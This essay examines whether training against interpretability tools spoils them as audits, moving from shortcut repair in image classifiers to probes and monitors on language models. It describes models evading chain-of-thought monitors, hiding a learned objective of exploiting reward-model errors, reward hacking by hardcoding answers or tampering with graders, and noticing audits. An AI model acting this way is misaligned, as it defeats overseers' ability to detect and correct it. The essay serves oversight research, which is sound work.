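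Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024), in *X-Hacking*, studied how much someone can change an explanation just by choosing among accurate models. They trained a random forest on each of 23 tabular data sets and noted which feature SHAP ranked highest. Then they ran an automated search for accurate models that ignored SHAP. On about a third of the data sets, that feature was no longer in the top three for almost every model more accurate than the forest, so anyone who wanted to report it as unimportant could have picked one of those models. On another third or so, the search found no such model. For susceptible features, a search that aimed for both accuracy and the desired explanation was about three times as fast as random sampling.

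The maps of these models may have been accurate. When several features carry the same information, a model can work without any one of them, so the selection would mislead people about the data rather than the model. This partly helps shortcut repair, because if twenty repaired networks differ in how much they use the corner patch, the one with the cleanest map may well be better than the average.

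It will also look better than it is. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, bound the size of this effect. Let φ<sub>i</sub> be the measured score of candidate i, μ<sub>i</sub> its true value and T the candidate chosen. If the errors in the scores have a spread of about σ, without heavy tails, then

$$\big|\mathbb{E}[\phi_T - \mu_T]\big| \le \sigma\sqrt{2\,I(T;\phi)}$$

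The mutual information I measures how much the developer's choice depends on the scores. It is zero if the developer chooses before seeing them, and log m if the developer picks the best-scoring of m equally good candidates. When the bound is applied to attribution maps, σ is the size of the explainer's errors. The bound is 1.2σ for picking the best-scoring of two networks and 2.4σ for the best-scoring of twenty. Picking at random from the top five of twenty lowers the bound to 1.7σ.

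Suppose the real differences in reliance and the explainer's errors are both normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Among twenty networks, the one with the cleanest map then looks about 2.6σ cleaner than average, with half of that difference due to lower reliance and half to explainer error.

Gradient descent on the map exerts far more pressure than picking from a list of finished networks, because it adjusts the weights and can produce errors that none of the twenty networks would have had. If the list contained every setting of just 1,000 weights stored in 32 bits each, the bound would exceed 200σ, which is too large to rule anything out.

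### Rejecting a model or training on the test

A fixed pass mark puts much less pressure on the map than choosing the best score. The Alignment Forum post *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* makes this point about tests for misaligned AI systems, those with goals their developers did not intend. In its example, 10% of training ideas give an aligned system, and the test passes 90% of aligned systems and 10% of misaligned ones. If developers discard every system that fails and try another idea at random, the first to pass has a 50% chance of being aligned, by Bayes' rule. If they instead train on the test and misaligned systems can easily learn to pass, the chance probably stays near 10%.

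The same arithmetic holds for shortcuts. In the invented example used earlier, 30% of networks have the shortcut, and 20% of those and 90% of sound networks have clean maps. Discarding networks until one has a clean map leaves a 9% chance that it has the shortcut, the same as after a single audit, and means trying about one and a half networks on average. After training on the map, the chance was 29%.

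This requires each attempt to be an independent draw with known odds. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post, points out that real attempts share data, code and assumptions. Every rejection is therefore also evidence that the method doesn't work. Suppose a developer thinks a new repair is equally likely to leave the shortcut in 10% of networks or in 90%. If the first network has a clean map, the chance that it has the shortcut is 18%. If the first four networks fail the check and the fifth has a clean map, the chance that the fifth has the shortcut is 66%. An auditor who starts from the same assumption but sees only the fifth network would put that chance at 18%.

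The reply also gives the condition under which training on the test is still the better choice. In the case of shortcuts, it becomes

$$\text{odds}(\text{sound} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{P(\text{clean} \mid \text{sound})}{P(\text{clean} \mid \text{shortcut})} \times \text{odds}(\text{sound})$$

Training on the map can change both factors on the right. In the earlier example it cut the ratio from 4.5 to 1.04, so it would have to raise the odds of a sound network more than fourfold to offset this. A robust penalty might do that where no data-level fix works. A developer who can train only once may also prefer a better chance of a sound network to a test whose failures they can't act on. For developers who can train more than once, the reply recommends using the test to learn which methods to drop, which works better than resampling blindly.

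### Three rounds of repair on skin lesions

*Reveal to Revise*, by Pahde and colleagues, organises the repair of shortcuts as a repeated cycle of four steps. First, the developer looks for a suspicious pattern, either by clustering attribution maps or by inspecting what parts of the network respond to. The second step locates the artefact and produces masks automatically. The third step repairs the network, and the fourth measures its accuracy on images with the artefact pasted in and how much attribution remains on the artefact.

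Pahde and colleagues ran three rounds on a skin lesion classifier, using a gradient penalty each time. They kept the earlier penalties so that the network would not relearn an old shortcut. All values in the table are percentages.

| | Start | After pen marks | After plasters | After rulers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attribution on pen marks | 18.4 | 13.1 | 12.8 | 14.6 |
| Attribution on plasters | 45.5 | 35.0 | 16.8 | 15.7 |
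| Attribution on rulers | 24.2 | 21.3 | 16.8 | 8.5 |
| Accuracy with pasted pen marks | 71.8 | 72.2 | 72.3 | 72.4 |
| Accuracy with pasted plasters | 71.5 | 72.6 | 74.6 | 74.5 |
| Accuracy with pasted rulers | 68.7 | 68.4 | 68.6 | 71.8 |
| Accuracy on original images | 80.1 | 80.0 | 79.7 | 79.9 |

The attribution maps improved much more than the model's behaviour. Attribution on rulers fell by about two thirds over the three rounds, but accuracy on images with pasted rulers rose by only 3.1 points and stayed 8.1 points below accuracy on the original images. Some of that gap may be due to rulers covering parts of the lesion.

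The plaster penalty also made rulers look less important before any correction had targeted them. It lowered attribution on rulers from 21.3% to 16.8%, while accuracy with pasted rulers changed by 0.2 points. The attribution maps came from a held-out explainer, layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer.

The tests with pasted artefacts make the cycle much safer than one that relies on maps alone. But a developer who stops when the maps show nothing suspicious has still selected for shortcuts that the explainer misses. This would happen with data-level fixes too, because each round removes only the shortcuts the developer has seen. On the hand X-rays, a cycle that used clustering alone would have ended with no shortcut detected, while the model still used the letter "L".

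Repeated rounds also bias the audit, because developers adapt their repairs to the audit images. Smith (2017), in *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis*, reviews results showing that this bias stays small if earlier analyses reveal little information about the data. *Subsampling Suffices for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2023) gives a rough limit for queries that each read w random examples out of n. The extra bias stays below the sample's ordinary bias while the number of queries, multiplied by the number of possible answers, is at most n/w. With 1,000 audit images, 20 per audit and a pass-or-fail answer, this allows about 25 audits. With scores on a ten-point scale, it allows five. The limit addresses overfitting to the audit images, but not problems the explainer fails to detect.

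### A working protocol

Before training starts, the developer should set aside a set of audit images, a way of editing them that training won't use, and an explainer that measures finite changes, such as the change in predicted probability when part of an image is covered. Someone outside the project should hold all three and report only whether the model passes or fails. The developer can then choose the penalty strength, checkpoint and data set by accuracy on a separate set of edited images, rather than by any attribution map.

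If an attribution loss is still needed after perturbing the marked region, it should penalise only attribution to the marked shortcut, so that auditors can still find other shortcuts in the rest of the attribution map.

The log should list every network trained for the project, with the reason for keeping or discarding it. It should also record which explainers were used in the loss, which ones anyone looked at while making choices, and every audit result.

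Developers can use planted shortcuts to test whether an explainer is still useful for auditing after a repair. The developer adds a known shortcut to a copy of the training data, runs the whole repair process on several networks, and uses edits to find the ones that still rely on the shortcut. If the explainer marks the shortcut hardly more often in these networks than in sound ones, its clean maps no longer count as evidence after that repair. If the explainer was part of the loss, its clean maps should not count as evidence from the start, at least inside the mask, unless the same test shows that it still works. Any shortcut the explainer does mark should still be tested with edits.

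## The same dispute over language models

Developers of language models face a similar choice with tools for inspecting a model's internals. A common one is a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property, such as whether a statement is true, from the model's activations. A developer can use a probe to check a finished model, or include the probe's score in the training objective. If the model was trained to score well on the probe, a good score may be weak evidence, for the same reason that a clean attribution map may be weak evidence after training with an attribution loss.

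### A rule against training on the tool

In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in disaster. In it he argued that training against a detector of "unaligned thoughts" partly removes the thoughts and partly makes them harder to detect: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, quotes the passage in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026). Losing the detector would matter because, according to another item in the version of the list published as MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, an AI that understands its situation could choose its outputs to deceive the people checking it, so they couldn't rely on its behaviour to tell whether it was deceiving them.

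The best-known experimental evidence comes from a 2025 OpenAI study by Baker and colleagues. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a second model can monitor that text for signs of misbehaviour. When the researchers trained models against such a monitor, the models learned to evade detection. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* (2026), a review of research on training with model internals, explains that the written reasoning becomes less likely to trigger the monitor while the unwanted behaviour remains. An attribution loss fails in the same way if it removes the shortcut from the attribution map but the model still relies on it.

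In a March 2025 post called *The Most Forbidden Technique*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz turned the concern into a rule. As Byrnes quotes it, the rule is that developers should train only on a model's final output, not on the method that produced it or the technique people use to analyse that method. Mowshowitz argues that people need the technique to detect misbehaviour, and that training on the technique teaches the model to defeat it. Applied to image classifiers, his rule would allow data-level fixes and forbid attribution losses.

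### Choosing what a model learns from an example

Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, wants to use them in training. Its chief scientist, Tom McGrath, set out the plan in February 2026 in Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. He starts from the claim that a model picks up everything its training data reward, including correlations nobody intended. In his example, the training text contains solutions to simple maths problems written in the voice of a pirate. A model trained on it gets better at maths and also starts talking like a pirate all the time.

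To see what an example would teach, Goodfire uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that breaks a model's activations into many features, each with a direction that people can try to label. For feature j, the score is

$$a_j = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_j(t)\,\langle d_j,\, g_t\rangle$$

where f<sub>j</sub>(t) is how active the feature is at token t, d<sub>j</sub> is its direction and g<sub>t</sub> is the gradient at that token. This is the input × gradient explainer applied to features inside the model, so it can miss a feature whose gradient happens to be small. A developer who sees high scores for both arithmetic and pirate speech could then try to keep the first and discard the second.

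McGrath expects that removing a feature's direction from the gradient, the obvious way to discard it, will eventually fail, because pirate speech still helps the model predict the text and the model will find another way to represent it. He therefore wants methods that don't block the model from learning something that helps it fit the data. An attribution loss on the coloured square creates the same conflict, because using the colour still helps the model predict the labels.

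According to a footnote in the essay, developers could also handle the pirate by other means, such as training on pairs of solutions with and without pirate speech. That would be a data-level fix, much like showing the same coat with a red square and with a blue one. Goodfire argues for working on the gradient instead, on the grounds that this needs no additional data and can treat each example separately.

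McGrath accepts that using interpretability in training could spoil it as a check, and suggests using different tools for training and testing. Training tools run at every step and so must use little compute, which means training could use SAEs and similar decompositions. Testing happens once before release, so it can use tools that need more compute, such as models that answer questions about another model's activations, or AI agents that investigate a model over a long period. This is the same split as with explainers for image classifiers, plus a sensible rule for assigning the tools. But a tool that uses more compute isn't necessarily independent of the training tools, and McGrath acknowledges that shared assumptions about how models represent concepts limit how much the tools can differ.

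### What the hallucination experiment measured

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) reports Goodfire's first full test. The researchers tried to reduce hallucinations, false claims that a model presents as fact, in Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model with public weights. Gemma wrote long answers to factual questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model with web search, then picked out the claims and labeled the false ones. The researchers trained probes to predict these labels from Gemma's activations.

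One probe locates the claims in a text and a second estimates whether each is false. When the second probe flags a claim, Gemma has to maintain, retract or correct it. Two more probes grade the retractions and corrections, and their scores are part of the reward for reinforcement learning, which makes high-reward responses more likely. The reward also includes Gemma's own ratings of whether the text is readable and on topic. The two grading probes run on a frozen copy of the original model, which processes the text written by the model in training.

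| Setup | Reduction in hallucinations |
| --- | --- |
| Original model, with monitoring and corrections inserted in the text | about 31% |
| Trained model on its own | 10% |
| Trained model, with corrections kept outside the text | 31% |
| Trained model, with the best of 32 corrections inserted in the text | 58% |

More than half of the headline 58% was available without any training. Inserting a correction makes later claims in the same answer more accurate, even when the original model writes the correction. The 10% is better evidence that training changed the model, because it needs no monitor. It also didn't come from saying less, since the trained model made 63.4 claims per answer and the original made 63.6. Gemini chose the trained model's answers in 50.9% of 1,000 comparisons, and most benchmark scores barely changed.

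This experiment includes a separate test of the behaviour, which many disputes about language models lack. The probes supplied the reward, while Gemini with web search measured the reported reductions. But the probes were trained to imitate Gemini, so the test would miss errors they shared. Prasad and colleagues also checked labels by hand. Using Gemini as the reward for the first 300 training steps would have cost about $344,000, compared with $3,800 for the probes.

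In Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, the reward probes still worked after training. When the researchers used the probes to pick the best of 32 corrections, running them on the original model's activations or the trained model's made essentially no difference. That comparison used a single training run. In a post about the paper, Goodfire calls the result encouraging but "only a first data point". Prasad and colleagues think it plausible that the model would learn to evade the probes under further optimisation.

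The two monitoring probes were never part of the reward, so they are closer to a held-out explainer. On the trained model, without corrections inserted, 88% of the claims they flagged were false, and they caught 61% of the false claims. If, for illustration, 20% of all claims were false, a claim the probes didn't flag would have about a 9% chance of being false. The probes still provide useful evidence after training, although they miss many hallucinations.

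### Why a frozen copy changes the problem

Let π<sub>θ</sub>(y) be the probability that a model with weights θ writes the text y, and let R<sub>θ</sub>(y) be the reward. If a probe reads the activations of the model in training, the reward for a fixed text also depends on θ. The gradient of the expected reward then has two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R_\theta(y)] = \mathbb{E}\big[R_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta R_\theta(y)\big]$$

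The first part makes high-scoring texts more likely. The second raises the score of a given text by changing the activations behind it, so a model could satisfy the probe without behaving differently. Policy-gradient methods, the usual kind of reinforcement learning for language models, use only the first part. According to *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, *The Obfuscation Atlas*, by Taufeeque and colleagues, proves that these methods put no direct pressure on activations to fool a probe.

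An attribution loss has only the second kind of gradient, because the training images and their labels are fixed. The optimiser can lower the penalty only by changing how the network computes its response to the images.

Using a frozen copy makes the second part zero, which goes further than dropping it. The reward then depends only on the text, so two models that write the same texts with the same probabilities get the same reward, whatever their activations. Data-level fixes have the same property because their loss depends only on the network's outputs. In this respect, Goodfire's experiment resembles a data-level fix more than an attribution loss, even though it trains on an interpretability tool.

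| Training signal | Does the gradient pass through the measure? | Can the score improve while the final output stays the same? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attribution loss on a classifier | Yes | Yes |
| Probe in the loss, reading the model in training | Yes | Yes |
| Probe in the reward, reading the model in training | No | Yes, if activations drift |
| Probe in the reward, reading a frozen copy | No | No, if it grades only the final output |
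| Monitor of written reasoning in the reward | No | Yes, if the reasoning changes |

This method wouldn't work for image classifiers. If a frozen copy of the classifier computed the map of a fixed training image, the map would never change, and the penalty would be a constant with no effect on the weights. The method works for a language model because the model generates new text for the copy to process. A developer could use a frozen classifier's maps to decide which images to edit or reweight, but that would be a data-level fix.

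Using a frozen copy still leaves some pressure on the measure, because a model could learn to write false corrections that score well. OpenAI's 2025 result shows that this indirect pressure can be enough, since gradients don't pass through a monitor of written reasoning either.

Byrnes looks for a similar separation in the human brain. People feel bad when they merely believe that a distant friend is suffering, so he infers that the reward system reads some of the brain's beliefs. He thinks this works because reward updates desires, while prediction errors update beliefs. Reward therefore doesn't directly train the beliefs to become harder for the reward system to read. Language models have no such division, and he thinks the straightforward version of the technique is almost certainly a very bad idea for them. He concedes that even in the brain-like design, a deceptive plan that arose by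 chance and escaped the detector would still earn reward and become more common.

### Nanda's defence and the replies

The Google DeepMind interpretability researcher Neel Nanda has defended research on using models' internals in training. He doesn't know whether frontier developers should use such methods, but he thinks it would be a mistake not to find out. Safe training requires ways to specify good behaviour when outputs are hard to judge. Some of what developers want may be easier to specify from internals, such as whether a model acted well for the right reasons or only because it knew someone was watching.

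His most general argument is that all training optimises a proxy. People accept this for behaviour, reject it for written reasoning and rarely consider it for internals, and he sees no fundamental reason to draw the lines there. The critics answer that the lines follow from the need for a held-out detector. If a developer trains on behaviour, an auditor can still check the written reasoning and then the activations. If the developer trains on the activations and the bad behaviour disappears, the activations may only have become harder to read, and the auditor has no deeper level left to check.

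This reply is good, but it treats all tools for inspecting a model's internals as one. Nanda points out that a linear probe might break while a more complex probe, or a probe for a different concept, still works. The image experiments support both sides, since the gradient penalty on the decoy digits also blanked the integrated-gradients map but not the LIME or Grad-CAM maps. Auditors therefore have to test, for each pair of tools, whether training against one leaves the other useful.

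He also distinguishes frozen probes from probes that developers retrain during training. If training defeats a frozen probe, a new probe may still find the property afterwards. If developers keep refitting the probe and training against each new version, they push the model towards a state where no such probe can read the property. Nanda argues that this pressure accumulates, in reply to the objection that each refit repeats the same risk, so a developer who accepted it once should accept it again. There is little evidence so far. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* notes that Taufeeque and colleagues found periodic retraining made little difference to how often training produced honest models, but that doesn't settle what many more rounds would do.

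An attribution loss resembles the retrained probe in that training recomputes the attribution map from the current weights at every step, although the formula stays fixed. Any change that makes the map less accurate can therefore lower the penalty immediately.

Nanda's last argument was that interpretability hadn't yet proved its worth as a test. He knew of no lie detector he trusted, and regarded the interpretability results in developers' safety reports as experimental. Some of his critics worry more about the burden of proof, because they expect companies to adopt any method that seems to fix a problem such as reward hacking, where a model earns reward by cheating, unless someone has already shown that the method ruins the detectors. Nanda thinks this effect would be easy to demonstrate if it is real, and wants researchers to look for it. He also expected technical difficulty to delay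 adoption, but another participant estimated that adding probes to a training system would take at most a few days. Difficulty therefore probably won't delay adoption much, at least for a simple probe in the reward.

### How easily a model can disguise the feature

Another argument made in 2026 replaces the general rule with two questions about each case: how far can a model disguise the features the tool reads without damaging its own performance, and how strongly does training reward the behaviour the tool is supposed to remove? The rule is a good guide when disguise does little damage and training strongly rewards the behaviour, but a worse one when hiding the feature would hurt the model's performance more than giving up the behaviour.

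The coloured square is close to the worst case on both counts, since using it helps the model on its task and, as in the tanh example, the model can hide that use without performing any worse. Hallucinations are a much easier case. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* says Prasad and colleagues succeeded because a model can easily state what it knows and otherwise admit ignorance, which gives it an honest way to earn the reward. Nanda similarly argues that a method only needs to be harder to get around than the desired behaviour is to learn.

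*The Story So Far*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives an example closer to a shortcut. A developer wants a hiring model that ignores race, so they penalise it for using its internal concept of race while rewarding it for doing its tasks well. If race helps to predict the decisions in the training data, the rewards conflict, as they do for the square. In this case, the developer could conceivably fix the problem through the data, by training on pairs of applications that differ only in cues to the applicant's race and have the same correct answer.

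A probe's accuracy before it enters the reward is a poor guide to what happens afterwards. In *How RL Design Determines Whether a Correctness Probe Is Safe*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained a small language model on arithmetic puzzles whose answers a program can check exactly. After 100 steps of training on answer correctness alone, a linear probe's AUC for detecting correct solutions had risen from 0.912 to 0.982, but performance collapsed when they put the probe into the reward.

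A mediocre probe can work well. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* describes an experiment on programming problems in which the model could tamper with the function that graded it. Penalising a probe's score removed the cheating in every run, although the probe was only about 80% accurate. The probe did better than a ground-truth monitor that the researchers had degraded to 90% accuracy. Models can be trained to evade activation monitors, and a minority of these runs showed signs of evasion.

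Optimisation can exploit an internal signal without changing the model's weights. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* describes a robot-control model whose SAE features tracked the task and its phases and seemed to be associated with success. When the robot chose among candidate actions using an SAE-based reward, its choices scored much higher on that reward than random ones, but it did not succeed more often. Similarly, choosing among trained classifiers by their attribution maps can favour the explainer's errors, even if no classifier was trained on the explainer's output.

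### Probes can fail without anyone training on them

An auditing tool can stop working even when it is left out of the training objective. Taufeeque and colleagues trained models, without using any probe, on programming tasks where the easiest way to get a high reward was to hardcode the expected answer. After training, the AUC of general-purpose deception probes on hardcoded solutions had fallen from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66, where 0.5 is guessing. The models also called hardcoding acceptable in 45% to 65% of responses, up from 10% to 40% before training.

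One interpretation is that the models no longer represented hardcoding as deceptive, in which case the probes still detected deception correctly but were no longer useful for finding hardcoding. A new probe trained on labelled examples of hardcoding from the same tasks detected it perfectly, but because it needed those labels, the probe would help only an auditor who already knew what to look for. Auditors have the same problem with unknown shortcuts in images.

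Adding a probe penalty caused no more drift than ordinary reinforcement learning. With a strong enough probe penalty, and a second penalty for writing too differently from the original model, training produced honest models that passed the tests as often as models with no incentive to cheat. This held for all four models in the study. These results are good evidence against an absolute ban on training against probes, at least for tasks where an honest solution is easy to find. But because ordinary reinforcement learning also causes drift, keeping probes out of training isn't enough to preserve them, much as fidelity scores fell after a data-level fix on the clothing images. Developers need to test the probe again after any substantial training.

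### What internals can tell an auditor now

The value of keeping interpretability out of training depends on how well it works as a check. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a test with a known answer. One group trained a model to exploit 52 errors it had learned to attribute to reward models, the AIs that score another model's responses during training. The errors included a supposed preference for chocolate in any recipe. The model also learned not to disclose that it was exploiting them. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing any of this.

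Three teams found the hidden objective. The fourth had no access to the training data and failed. The fastest success took one researcher 90 minutes with an SAE, but searching the training data for text similar in meaning to the researcher's prompt found the same documents just as well.

In a different test, SAEs did find something that a text search missed. When the model put chocolate in an omelette, searching for similar examples turned up only recipes, but some of the active SAE features were about reward-model errors. Anthropic turned those features on and off and confirmed that they caused the model to add chocolate. Even so, the company concluded that the work didn't show whether interpretability was valuable for audits in practice.

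Researchers have since moved towards practical uses. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, explain that the Google DeepMind team had turned from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models towards problems it could solve directly. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, these descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. On a benchmark of deliberately misaligned models, AI agents did better with the tool than without it, and could succeed even without the training data that had been crucial in 2025.

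The descriptions can sound plausible without being accurate, because training rewards only the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings by other methods.

Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026) describes how Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted towards work that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey says this is partly because written reasoning is becoming less useful for monitoring. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Anthropic also uses interpretability to investigate why its models misbehaved in real incidents. It now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey doesn't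 consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

Nanda's doubts about interpretability as a test still carry some weight, but less than before, because the tools now find real problems and the main alternative is getting worse. Both changes give developers more reason to keep a working probe out of the training objective, though a clean result from the probe is still not strong evidence that a model is safe.

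### Which conclusions carry over from image classifiers

In both settings, developers optimise a proxy and may then want to treat it as evidence. If a score was part of the objective, a good value mainly shows that the optimisation worked. Prasad and colleagues could claim more because they counted false statements with a web search, as could Dembinsky and colleagues, who changed the shortcut and measured accuracy.

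The preference for data-level fixes carries over only partly to language models. A developer can express a coat classifier's unwanted behaviour in training examples by showing coats with blue squares. Developers can also write examples of talking like a pirate and, with more difficulty, of treating applicants differently by race. They may not be able to do this for a hidden objective. If a deceptive model and an honest one give the same answers on every training example, no labels on those answers can favour the honest one. For such behaviour, a training signal from the model's internals has more to offer than an attribution loss usually has for a coloured square.

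Ground-truth tests are hardest to find for hidden objectives. An auditor can learn whether a classifier uses the square by changing its colour and comparing the two predictions. Fact-checking takes more work, but it is reliable too. For hidden objectives, the reliable answers come from models in which researchers planted the objective themselves. More capable models make the problem harder because they may recognise an audit. An ordinary classifier can't do this, but Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes believed that it was being audited. If a model changed its behaviour for that reason, the failure would be the adversarial form of Goodhart's law. An attribution loss on a classifier can fail without any such adversarial behaviour.

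Gradient descent often failed to find the flat, misleading responses that would have satisfied a penalty on a small network, but that is weak evidence about a model with billions of weights and many ways to represent the same concept. The low rate of evasion in the hallucination experiment is also weak evidence that models would rarely evade attribution losses, because no gradient passed through the probes and the model had an easy honest option.

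One proposed compromise is to keep an older model without such training. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* argues that people shouldn't trust a model trained on interpretability tools any more than its predecessor, and that evaluations should use the predecessor. The tools still work as before on the predecessor, so evaluating it may well expose problems that the later model inherited. But this can't show that the later training fixed those problems, just as a map of the original classifier can't show that its repair succeeded.

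The test with planted shortcuts carries over better to language models. Before relying on a held-out tool, a developer could give several copies of a model a known hidden objective, then run the intended training on them with another tool in the reward. Because the developer knows what was planted, they can test directly which copies still pursue the objective and measure how often the held-out tool misses it in those copies. Anthropic's auditing game already provides most of the method. The result would be most reliable for objectives like the planted one, so the developer should repeat the test with different kinds of objectives and whenever the training method changes.
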